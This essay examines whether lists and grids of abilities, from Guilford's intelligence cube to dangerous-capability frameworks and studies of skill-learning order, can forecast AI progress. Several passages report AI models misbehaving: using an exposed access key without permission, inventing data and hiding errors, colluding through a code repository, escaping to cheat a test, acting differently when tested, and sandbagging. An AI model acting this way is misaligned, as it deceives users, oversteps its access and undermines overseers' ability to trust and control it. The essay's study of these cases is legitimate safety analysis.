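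Horn and Knapp showed that Guilford's evidence for the cube was weak, but not that the cube was false. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) tested the cube more strictly on seven of his data sets, using a method that can reject a proposed structure. Models with independent abilities did not fit. A version of Guilford's model with correlated abilities fitted better than a rival classification of the same tests, which suggests that his categories were not arbitrary. Guilford later accepted that many of the abilities were correlated, a large concession for someone who had begun by rejecting the idea that one general ability connects them.

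The best-known verdict on Guilford's model came from the American psychologist John Carroll, whose *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) reanalysed more than 460 data sets, including many of Guilford's, without trying to fit them to the cube. Carroll found three layers: many narrow abilities, a few broad ones, and a general ability at the top. He called Guilford's model a "somewhat eccentric aberration" in the history of the field and was troubled that textbooks had made it seem widely accepted.

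Parts of Guilford's work outlasted the cube. He drew attention to creativity when intelligence tests mostly ignored it, and psychologists still use tests of divergent production, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick. These tests can be useful even to people who don't believe in the other cells. In a memoir published in the same year as Carroll's book, Comrey still put the number of verified abilities at more than 100 out of 180. That figure is best read as a count of the cells for which Guilford and his colleagues had written tests and obtained the loadings they wanted.

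### What the crossed lists lacked

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky used crossed lists more modestly, as a method for inventing things. In his "morphological box", the inventor lists a device's main features and the options for each, then considers every combination. For instance, an engine might burn fuel continuously or in pulses, and might take oxygen from the air or carry its own. Two features with two options each give four designs, and every further feature multiplies the number.

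Zwicky's 1943 box for jet engines had 576 combinations. According to Erich Jantsch's *Technological Forecasting in Perspective* (1967), they included the designs behind two weapons that Germany was then developing in secret, the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket. Such a box can keep an engineer from overlooking a possibility, but this one gave no reason to expect those two designs before the other 574, so it did not forecast either weapon. Crossing out self-contradictory combinations does not rank the ones that remain.

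Guilford wanted his grid to be more than a list of possibilities, so he needed evidence that its three dimensions correspond to separate parts of how people think. Mendel's counts had provided evidence that the shape and colour of peas are inherited independently, but Guilford relied mainly on factors that he had rotated to match the grid's cells.

Someone who maps the abilities of AI systems could easily repeat Guilford's mistake. Suppose a designer crosses skills such as planning, persuasion and programming with fields such as biology, finance and cybersecurity. The designer can write a benchmark for every cell, and some systems will score higher than others on each one. That would not make "planning in biology" a separate ability, especially as AI systems' scores, like those of Guilford's students, show a strong general factor. Before treating it as separate, the designer should check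 whether its benchmark predicts anything that the other benchmarks do not. The designer can also easily copy Horn and Knapp's test by shuffling the labels on the benchmarks, repeating the analysis and seeing whether the map fits any worse.

The planetary rule was weak because its formula was flexible and there were very few planets to test it on. A check for rigged tests would not have caught this, because nobody could adjust Uranus to fit the rule. More cases eventually exposed the weakness, but they came slowly. In 1845 astronomers had seven planets and Ceres in fair agreement with the rule, and no way to tell from the rule itself whether the doubling would continue to an eighth planet.

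## What lists of machine abilities named in advance

Lists of what computers can and cannot do go back decades, and some are old enough to check against what happened. Economists wrote several of the early ones to predict which jobs computers would take over. Lists of dangerous AI abilities mostly date from 2023 onwards. These have largely come true, but they ruled out very little. The economists made bolder predictions and got more of them wrong.

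### Which work would computers take over?

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into routine and non-routine tasks. A task is routine if a programmer can write explicit rules for it, as with bookkeeping or sorting parts. They expected computers to replace people at routine tasks, but only to make them more productive at non-routine mental tasks, such as legal writing or medical diagnosis. They expected little effect on non-routine manual work, such as cleaning buildings or driving trucks.

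Their reasoning suited the computers of the time. Programmers had to spell out every step, and nobody can spell out how to recognise a face or write a moving letter. The rule was also specific enough to be proved wrong. In a 2004 book, Levy and Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. Six years later, Google announced that it had cars driving themselves on public roads.

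Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, tried again in 2013. They accepted that machine learning was moving into non-routine work, but named three bottlenecks that would still hold it back: perception and manipulation (such as handling objects in a cramped space), creative intelligence, and social intelligence. With other machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. A statistical model then extended those judgements to 702 occupations, using ratings of how much each one requires skills such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The resulting probabilities depend on opinions about 70 jobs, despite their apparent precision. Frey and Osborne thought the automation might take a decade or two.

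| Work | Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) | Frey and Osborne's chance of automation (2013) | AI by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Computers help people | Authors: 4% | Writes fluent prose on most subjects |
| Drawing | Computers help people | Fine artists: 4% | Makes pictures from a description |
| Programming | Computers help people | Application developers: 4%; programmers: 48% | Completes many software tasks alone |
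| Manual work in varied places | Little effect | Roofers: 90% | Robots do little of it, though driverless taxis operate in several cities |

Programming is the easiest of these abilities to measure. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed over 40%.

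Frey and Osborne estimated the chance that computers could do whole jobs, giving authors and artists 4% and roofers 90%. They got the order wrong, because AI learned to write and draw while people still did the roofing. This doesn't strictly refute the low figures for authors and artists, since an author's job involves more than producing fluent pages. Frey and Osborne correctly named manipulation as a bottleneck, but their ratings still made roofing look easy to automate.

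Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, traces such mistakes to a habit of picturing future AI as a better version of current AI. Frey and Osborne wrote that what a computer can do depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. Deep learning removed that limit, because a language model learns from examples and can do tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for. The criticism is a little harsh, since Frey and Osborne had allowed for machine learning elsewhere in their paper. They also expected computers to do best where people can measure success. This has held up, though now because developers can train a model by rewarding it for success.

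In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, published a table of what AI could do. Each row paired an input with an output, such as a loan application with whether the applicant will repay, or an English sentence with its French translation. Erdil points out that the table left out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, but Ng was describing existing AI, so the omissions were not false predictions. His forecast was a rule of thumb that AI could already or would soon automate most mental tasks that take a person less than a second of thought. Thinking time is a usable variable for ordering tasks, because we can measure it in people without looking at any AI. But the rule didn't predict how soon AI would automate longer tasks.

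A fixed list of abilities can also distort a forecast of AI's effects. Erdil reconstructs an estimate that the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. About 20% of tasks were exposed to language models, and automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would cut the total cost of those tasks by about 15%, so the same money would buy about 17.6% more (1/0.85 = 1.176):

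0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.008

The result is 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's own figure of about 0.7% over ten years. Each step is reasonable for the language models of the time, but the calculation leaves out every task AI might learn to do by 2034.

Erdil prefers to ask how hard a task is in itself. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but hardly any time to refine scientific ability, so Erdil expects machines to match people at science before housework. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation in the 1980s, and it fits the record on manual work better than Frey and Osborne's estimates do. The evidence on science is less independent, because models had already beaten biologists with PhDs on the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended questions at the start of 2024, before Erdil's essay appeared in March 2025.

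### Nine dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) listed nine capabilities that could help cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes.

| Capability | What it includes | Evidence by late 2026 | Arrived? |
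|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting flaws, avoiding detection | First expert-level task in 2025, OpenAI's Critical level in 2026 | Yes |
| Deception | Telling believable lies and keeping them up | Models invented data and hid errors | Yes, in simple forms |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing beliefs, getting people to act | Chatbots shifted political attitudes in large trials | Yes, in trials |
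| Political strategy | Gaining influence among many actors | No comparable tests | Unclear |
| Weapons acquisition | Obtaining weapons or helping to build them | Workable laboratory instructions from late 2024 | Partly |
| Long-horizon planning | Carrying out and adapting plans with many steps | Hour-long software tasks | Partly |
| AI development | Building AI systems or speeding up those who do | Simplified research tasks | Partly |
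| Situational awareness | Telling a test from real use | Some models noticed tests and acted differently | Yes |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping, earning money, running copies | Over 60% on simplified tests in 2025, an escape in 2026 | Partly |

Eight of the nine have arrived at least partly, but some had begun to appear before the list was published. Shevlane and colleagues mention that evaluators had already used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI had also tested GPT-4's ability to hack and to buy certain chemicals. For these items, the list was partly based on results that were already known.

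The descriptions are also broad. Weapons acquisition, for example, ranges from giving someone instructions for a known weapon to making scientific discoveries that lead to new ones. A forecast this broad, with no deadline, can hardly be wrong. Because the descriptions are so broad, the evidence for several items is mixed.

In biology, the UK AI Security Institute found that novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is weak evidence that the model helped, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder. By contrast, AI had no significant effect in the trial with 153 participants.

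The institute found that AI models could change people's political attitudes. Larger models did so more, but training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Yet a separate experiment did not find the feared effect on people's beliefs. People who researched political issues with AI ended up about as well informed as people who searched the web.

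Deception is the item where capability and propensity are hardest to separate. *OpenAI调整安全问题披露机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, describes six cases that OpenAI published in September 2026. In one, a user asked about a California county's revenue. The model found an exposed access key in public code and used it without permission. When it still could not get the data, it invented some and attributed it to the source the user had named. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model left summaries for their own later work that included instructions to hide errors from the user. Inventing a figure takes little skill, so these cases are better evidence of what models will do than of how well they can lie. OpenAI warned against using the cases to estimate how often such behavior occurs.

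### Did the list give an order?

Shevlane and colleagues gave no order for the nine capabilities and called the list non-exhaustive. They also warned that some abilities emerge only in larger models, which makes them harder to forecast by studying smaller ones.

The order in which capabilities arrived depends on where we draw the line for each one. On the UK AI Security Institute's tests, biology came first. Models surpassed experts on open-ended biology questions in early 2024 and on laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024, but did not complete an expert-level hacking task until 2025. On OpenAI's scale of severe harm, hacking was the first ability to reach the top level. A 2023 prediction that biology would come before hacking would therefore be right by the first measure and wrong by the second.

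Models also became capable of some steps of self-proliferation before others. When tested on each step separately, the best models of 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. The list mentions most of these steps but does not rank them.

The list has lasted well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, still includes eight of the nine capabilities in one risk category, omitting only long-horizon planning. Goodman would have called such categories entrenched, but researchers have mostly used them to decide what to test, which is different from using them to predict successfully.

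Dividing the categories more finely does not fix this. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) split hacking, self-proliferation, and biological and chemical weapons into dozens of narrower capabilities. It took the hacking ones from ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. ATT&CK has no entry for a technique that only a machine would produce until somebody has seen it. This did not matter for *PropensityBench*, which gave models simulated versions of the capabilities and measured whether they would use them. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases under pressure, and in 59.3% when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name.

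### How the companies changed their categories

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked the dangers of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI moved autonomous replication, sandbagging and bypassing safeguards into a second group for research because it understood them less well or had no good tests for them.

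Requiring a danger to be measurable makes sense for a company that has to act on test results. But it also means that an ability could arrive soon and pose a severe danger, yet stay off the tracked list because nobody knows how to measure it.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list for other reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category when it stopped testing for it specifically. A similar category returned through legal requirements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers must assess: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on legal compliance, has sections on both manipulation and loss of control. A reader who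 treated the tracked categories as a forecast would have concluded that persuasion became less likely in 2025 and more likely in 2026, although the models' abilities had not changed in that way.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their categories too. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework covered autonomy, biology, hacking and automated AI research. In 2025 the company added models that deceive their overseers, and later that year it added harmful manipulation. Anthropic's 2023 policy focused on biological weapons and on models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. In 2024 Anthropic made automated AI research a formal threshold, but hacking stayed on a list of abilities to investigate.

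| Category | Company and date | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy | OpenAI, December 2023 | Early tests of GPT-4, no model near the upper levels |
| Automated AI research | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | No model close to replacing a researcher |
| Deceiving overseers | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Models had deceived researchers in staged tests |
| Sandbagging | OpenAI, April 2025 | Models had done it in experiments |
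| Harmful manipulation | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Trials had measured how well models persuade |

The companies named hacking, weapons and automated research in their commitments before models were good at them. They added deceiving overseers, sandbagging and manipulation only after experiments had produced examples. Researchers had anticipated these later additions. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had already listed deception, manipulation and the ability to behave differently during tests.

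The best warning of timing came from watching OpenAI's own models. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that warning in December, two months before OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking. OpenAI's forecast was right, but it concerned models already in development.

### Tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to explain how somebody should choose the entries on such a list. He noted that the companies had published theirs with little explanation of how they arrived at them. A tripwire is an ability that should trigger costly precautions. Karnofsky wanted each one to have a plausible route to harm, potential damage in the tens of billions of dollars or more, and no cheap remedy. It should also be possible to test for, and it might arrive fairly soon. He proposed six:

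- guiding a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to make much worse weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up

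Karnofsky mostly considered what a human expert could do while working remotely, to keep to abilities that might arrive soon. This filter worked well for hacking, which can be done remotely. Astra's ability to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems comes close to the fifth tripwire, and Karnofsky had suggested that such work suits language models. He was less sure that it would do enough damage to justify the precautions, and he thought the case for huge damage was probably weaker for both hacking tripwires than for some of the others.

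Karnofsky also proposed a "limit eval" for each tripwire, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, an amateur would attempt a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon, with only the model for advice. Evaluators could then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the hard task requires. A model that fails one of these tests probably lacks the dangerous ability, and one that passes needs a harder test. A limit eval is a clear improvement on a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance", which Karnofsky quotes from OpenAI's first framework, because two evaluators could easily interpret that phrase differently.

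### Forecasts with dates

In late 2023, Google DeepMind also asked superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) when leading models would reach certain critical levels. The forecasters expected models to reach some of them in 2025 or 2027. Mary Phuong, who worked on both DeepMind's tests and the list of nine capabilities, described these forecasts in her 2024 talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*.

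These forecasts look good so far. OpenAI's models neared or reached its upper levels in biology and hacking in 2025 and 2026, and the forecasters were right to expect years rather than decades. But the match is rough, because OpenAI's levels differ from Google DeepMind's, and "some of the critical levels" would still fit if one level came early and another much later. A full score would compare each level with its own date. A forecaster who puts several abilities between 2025 and 2027 can get all the dates nearly right and still get the order wrong.

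The dates also came from the forecasters and not from the list of tests. The list gave them a definite question to answer, but nothing in it fixed the answer. Phuong wanted a more mechanical method and described one that measures how much help a model still needs. Suppose a model fails a task alone but succeeds if a person picks the best of eight suggestions at one step. Choosing one of eight takes three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. If the model needs that much help at four steps, it is 12 bits short of doing the task alone:

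4 × log₂ 8 = 12

If the model can't produce a useful suggestion, researchers can measure how likely it was to write a person's solution. A solution with a probability of about one in 1,000 counts as ten bits. Phuong hoped to plot this number over time and estimate when a model would need no help. A pass-or-fail test gives zero until the model first succeeds, whereas the number of bits can fall gradually before then. The tests were still too easy in 2024 to show that a model had reached a dangerous level. Scores on most of them rose by 10 to 20% in the two or three months between two of Google's Gemini models, and a few weeks of work to improve the models' performance added about another 30%.

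### Crossing abilities with risks

A more ambitious proposal would replace expert choice with a systematic search. *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a forum post that its author describes as 30 to 60 minutes of work, starts with a list of risks and a list of 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities. Analysts would ask which risks each combination of capabilities could enable. They could then watch for dangerous combinations before any model does anything dangerous.

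The number of combinations is the obvious problem. Each capability can be present or absent, so 15 capabilities give 32,768 (2¹⁵) combinations, and 50 give about 1.1 quadrillion. If extra abilities never remove a risk, analysts could skip most of these and find only the smallest combination sufficient for each risk, since any combination containing it would enable the risk too. But they would first need to know which abilities a dangerous task requires, and according to the post, this is difficult to determine.

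The post recommends starting from capabilities because people who start from a risk may look for evidence of what they already fear. That worry is reasonable, but asking what a combination of capabilities could enable has its own bias, because an imaginative analyst can nearly always think of something. An analyst considering memory, planning and language together could come up with fraud, blackmail or espionage without learning whether any model is close to being able to carry them out.

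The grid shares the weakness of Guilford's cube and lacks the cube's tests. The post lists as an advantage that people can add new capabilities and risks as they discover them, so finding a hazard outside the grid would lead them to enlarge it. The post also argues that a failure to complete the analysis would usefully show how complex the problem is. The grid could be as useful for prompting people to think of neglected dangers as Zwicky's box was for engines. To make a forecast from it, somebody would have to commit to a claim such as "a model above these three scores will be able to do this task", then test models on both sides of that threshold.

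### Hazards that the lists missed

It is hard to find a serious hazard that the lists missed completely. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 surprised OpenAI, but Shevlane and colleagues had already described a model that escapes its local environment by using a flaw in the underlying system. They had also warned that the worst scenarios would combine several dangerous capabilities. However, the lists did not connect such an escape with the motive in this case, which was to cheat on a test.

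OpenAI's framework included hacking, but the company still underestimated what the model that escaped could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was therefore not running its new monitoring on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected."

Emotional dependence is a better candidate for a missing hazard. In a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. When a popular companion service went down, posts on a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many described anxiety or lost sleep. None of the nine capabilities covers emotional dependence. Google DeepMind tested how well a model builds rapport, but it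 treated rapport as a way to get people to do something harmful. People who post on such a forum are probably more attached to chatbots than most users, and the harm may not be extreme by Shevlane and colleagues' standard. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was also writing about people's attachment to his chatbot in the 1970s, so the hazard was not unforeseen.

Some dangers grow even when AI gains no new abilities. The institute examined more than 1,000 tools that connect AI systems to financial services and found that, during the first half of 2025, new tools increasingly let AI carry out transactions instead of only reading data. Shevlane and colleagues left out risks that depend mainly on how society uses AI, because tests of a model reveal little about them. That limit makes sense for a guide to testing, but a forecast based on their list would cover only part of the danger.

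The lists also only partly anticipated copies of a model working together. 澎湃新闻 describes a case in which a model looking for a missing file used an internal code repository as a message board, leaving requests and replies across separate training exercises. Shevlane and colleagues had mentioned collusion between AI systems, but as a behaviour to look for in alignment tests rather than as a capability. Even so, nobody needed a new category to describe the case afterwards. Broad lists are hard to score by their misses because almost any surprise fits somewhere once people know about it.

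### The five questions

The answers below treat each scheme as a forecast, which is not what most of its creators intended.

| Scheme | Does a rule fix the places? | Is there an independent ordering variable? | Are properties stated? | Does it rule anything out? | Could a search fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and non-routine tasks | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks | No | Partly, skill ratings | Partly | Weakly | Yes, over two decades |
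| Nine dangerous capabilities | No | No | Loosely | No | Not without a deadline |
| Company thresholds | No | Levels within one danger | Yes | Very little | Not without a deadline |
| Karnofsky's tripwires | No | No | Yes | Very little | For one model at a time |
| Superforecasters' dates | No | No | Yes | Yes, by date | Yes |
| Capabilities crossed with risks | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks does best on these questions, which test whether a scheme makes a real prediction, even one that turns out to be wrong. It was badly wrong about writing and programming. Its rule described a limit of one way of programming computers, so it stopped working when people found another way.

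Evaluators can test a model for a listed dangerous ability and find it missing, but that result applies only to that model. Nobody would remove biological weapons from a framework because one model could not help make them. Evaluators would wait for the next model, and without a deadline they could wait indefinitely. The superforecasters' dates provide a deadline, so if no model had reached a critical level long after its date, that would count against the forecast.

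Lists of dangerous abilities come closest to ruling something out when they include a claim about the order in which abilities will arrive. Karnofsky gives three reasons to expect AI to automate AI research before research in fields such as robotics: developers are trying hardest to automate their own work, software experiments are quick, and the work needs little physical presence. He would be wrong if a model automated robotics research while it was still poor at AI research.

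## Whether prerequisites fix the order in which abilities appear

Nobody can do long division without being able to subtract. If complex abilities always need simpler ones in this way, prerequisites could supply the generating rule that the lists of dangerous abilities lack. The rule would also imply that no system masters a task before mastering its parts. Researchers have tested the idea on language models, but mostly with tasks such as spelling and translating single words, which are very different from hacking.

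### Learning the most useful skills first

One theory predicts an order without using prerequisites at all. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a language model knows comes in small indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a numbered list. A model either has a piece or lacks it. Training rewards a model for predicting text, so it should first learn the pieces that improve the most predictions. Michaud and colleagues also assumed that usefulness falls off steeply from one skill to the next:

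share of predictions that need the k-th skill ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

If α is 0.4, the value used in an experiment, a model needs the tenth skill about 1/25 as often as the first, and the hundredth about 1/630 as often. The errors from all the skills a model still lacks add up to its avoidable error, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α after it has learned n skills. Learning ten times as many skills therefore cuts that error by about 60%. Each skill arrives in a jump, but most of the jumps are so small that the total error falls smoothly.

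In the experiment, small networks learned 500 puzzles. Each puzzle was to determine, from a string of 100 ones and zeros, whether three particular positions held an odd number of ones. Some puzzles came up far more often than others, and the networks learned them roughly in order from most to least frequent. On any one puzzle, a network failed below a certain amount of training data and succeeded above it, but the average error over all 500 fell smoothly as the amount of data increased.

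Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues compared models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Some words became easy to predict once models reached a particular size, but predictions of most words improved over several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on several skills. Michaud and colleagues admit that gradual learning may be a simpler explanation.

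If the theory is right, researchers could in principle predict the order in which skills appear by measuring how often each is used, without testing any model. If a model needs 1,000 examples that call for a skill, and one passage in a million contains such an example, the model should learn the skill after about a billion passages. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting future abilities in this way. Counting the examples is hard because text is not labelled with the skills that help to predict it. Their method automatically sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into groups, many of which made sense. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the theory implied, but the method was uncertain by at least 0.2.

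The theory also treats skills as independent, although Michaud and colleagues suggested that a network of dependencies might be more realistic. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with a "Domino" model, in which some skills begin to develop only when others are complete. The theory usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. The Domino model seems closer to published results, but its predictions still don't match observations in some cases.

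### Why a long task can seem to arrive suddenly

Dependence on simpler abilities matters most when a task has many steps. If a task needs k steps, and a system succeeds at each with probability p regardless of how the others went, then:

P(whole task) = p × p × … × p = p^k

| Success on each step | 1 step | 5 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 3% |
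| 95% | 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 99% raises success on a 32-step task from less than one in 1,000 to 72%. A benchmark that scores only finished tasks would show almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, which is one explanation in the debate over whether abilities really emerge suddenly. Testing the individual steps would have shown steady progress throughout.

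The steps of a task need not be equally hard. Suppose a system succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine steps and 5% of the time on a tenth. It completes the whole task 4.6% of the time. Perfecting the first nine steps would raise that only to 5%, while improving the tenth to 99% would raise it to 90%.

A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so a system that works through every step of a task cannot reach 80% on the whole task before it reaches 80% on every step. This does not determine which steps reach 80% first, or limit how much later the system reaches 80% on the whole task.

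### The same order in different models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real language models learn in a common order. Of its 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as putting a word into capitals, turning "run" into "running", or translating a Spanish word. The other 38 were composite tasks that mostly chained simple ones together, so the researchers knew the parts in advance. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, takes the -ing form and then capitals. The researchers tested copies of each model saved at different stages of training, and noted when it first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters.

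The models learned the tasks in similar orders. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, changes of word form, and then translation, with the harder and composite tasks mostly at the end. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The correlation partly reflects which tasks were too hard for all the models, because tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, and accuracy on composites that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero.

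The evidence about prerequisites is weaker. In 54 of 76 composite cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either part. These cases include ties, so they do not all show a model learning the parts first. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one part, and in three cases before both. The paper lists only 38 composite tasks and does not explain the larger number of cases.

A strict prerequisite should have no exceptions, but three composite tasks emerged before both of their parts. All three involved giving a first letter. The paper's example of the simple first-letter task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the simple task may have been harder than anything the composites required. A model could also give the first letter of a French translation by learning which letter goes with which English word, without producing the translation.

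### Why the threshold matters

The common order appears clearly only when every model must reach the same accuracy for a task to count as learned. Liu and colleagues also tried relative thresholds, which require a model to reach some fraction of its own best score. The correlations below are for 36 pairs of models.

| When a task counts as learned | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
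| 80% accuracy, three times in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

A relative threshold, such as half of a model's best score, represents different levels of ability in different models. A weak model that never gets above 10% on a translation task passes this threshold at 5%, perhaps very early and without being able to translate. A strong model that eventually reaches 90% has to score 45% to pass it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fixed threshold marks the point at which a model can carry out the computation.

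A fixed threshold suits hazards because the danger depends on how well a model does the task, not on how close it is to its eventual best score. But a fixed threshold also makes the common order less surprising. Any model tends to reach 80% on easy tasks before hard ones, so the correlations may mostly show that the same tasks are easy for different models. A shared order could still be useful for forecasting, but it could arise without any task being a component of another.

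### Predicting a learning curve

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task changed during training. They recorded the activity inside a model while it did each task correctly. Then they left out one composite task at a time and estimated its learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar internal activity. The average R², here the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84 across models. In one model, R² was 0.99 for translating French into English capitals but 0.51 for translating English into French capitals.

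The method worked less well when Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks as a guide. The average error grew for every model, typically by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. In the largest model, the error more than doubled even though R² rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, because R² here can be high when a curve has the right shape but is at the wrong height. Composite tasks evidently had something in common that could not be seen in their parts.

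This is an impressive reconstruction rather than a forecast. The recorded activity came from correct answers, so the model could already do the task. Liu and colleagues also estimated accuracy at each point in training from accuracy on other tasks at the same point, not from earlier results. And they dropped composites whose accuracy hardly changed. In practice these were the ones that stayed near zero, which a forecaster would most want to know about.

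### Can different training change the order?

A true prerequisite should hold whatever text a model trains on, whereas a skill's usefulness depends on that text. Two of Liu and colleagues' models, Amber and Crystal, are the same size and belong to the same family, but Amber trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more computer code. The orders in which their abilities appeared had a correlation of 0.87, so this difference in data had little effect on them.

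Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, changed the training more drastically. They first trained a small model on formal derivations, strings of symbols in which each line follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic, and then on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens than a model that had skipped the logic. Its final accuracy was also higher, at 87.4% compared with 77.3%. A model that began with procedures such as sorting finished at 76.8%, so not all symbolic training produces this gain.

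The gains in learning speed were uneven, which can change the order in which skills appear. They were clearest for word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks. If a model normally learns one skill after 40 billion tokens and another after 50 billion, training that cuts 20 billion tokens from the second alone will make the model learn it first. Any two skills can swap places like this if neither depends on the other. The main results of Cheng and colleagues concern speed, so they make such swaps plausible but don't demonstrate one. They also come from a single full training run for each method, on a model with 254 million parameters.

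If a composite ability appeared before its component abilities, that would be stronger evidence against the idea of prerequisites. Faster learning of composites does not show that this happened, because models may have learned the components faster too.

### Dividing an attack into stages

Evaluators already apply similar reasoning to hazards. They divide a harmful operation into stages, test a model on skills from each and look for the stage that limits the operation. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a standard sequence of seven stages, from gathering information about a target to achieving the attack's goal. Ten security experts estimated the cost of each stage of repeating 13 historical attacks without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least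 10% of the total cost. Preparing the tools was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Gathering information was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%.

They then gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 challenges testing skills related to these bottlenecks. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. It often made small errors in its commands, which mattered most in long sequences, or kept trying minor variations of an approach that had failed.

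The limiting stage differed between people and Gemini. Exploiting flaws accounted for only about 10% of the human effort, but it was the model's weakest skill. The comparison is rough, because the challenges for different skills may not have been equally difficult. Still, it is a reason for caution about using human effort to predict the order in which AI will acquire skills.

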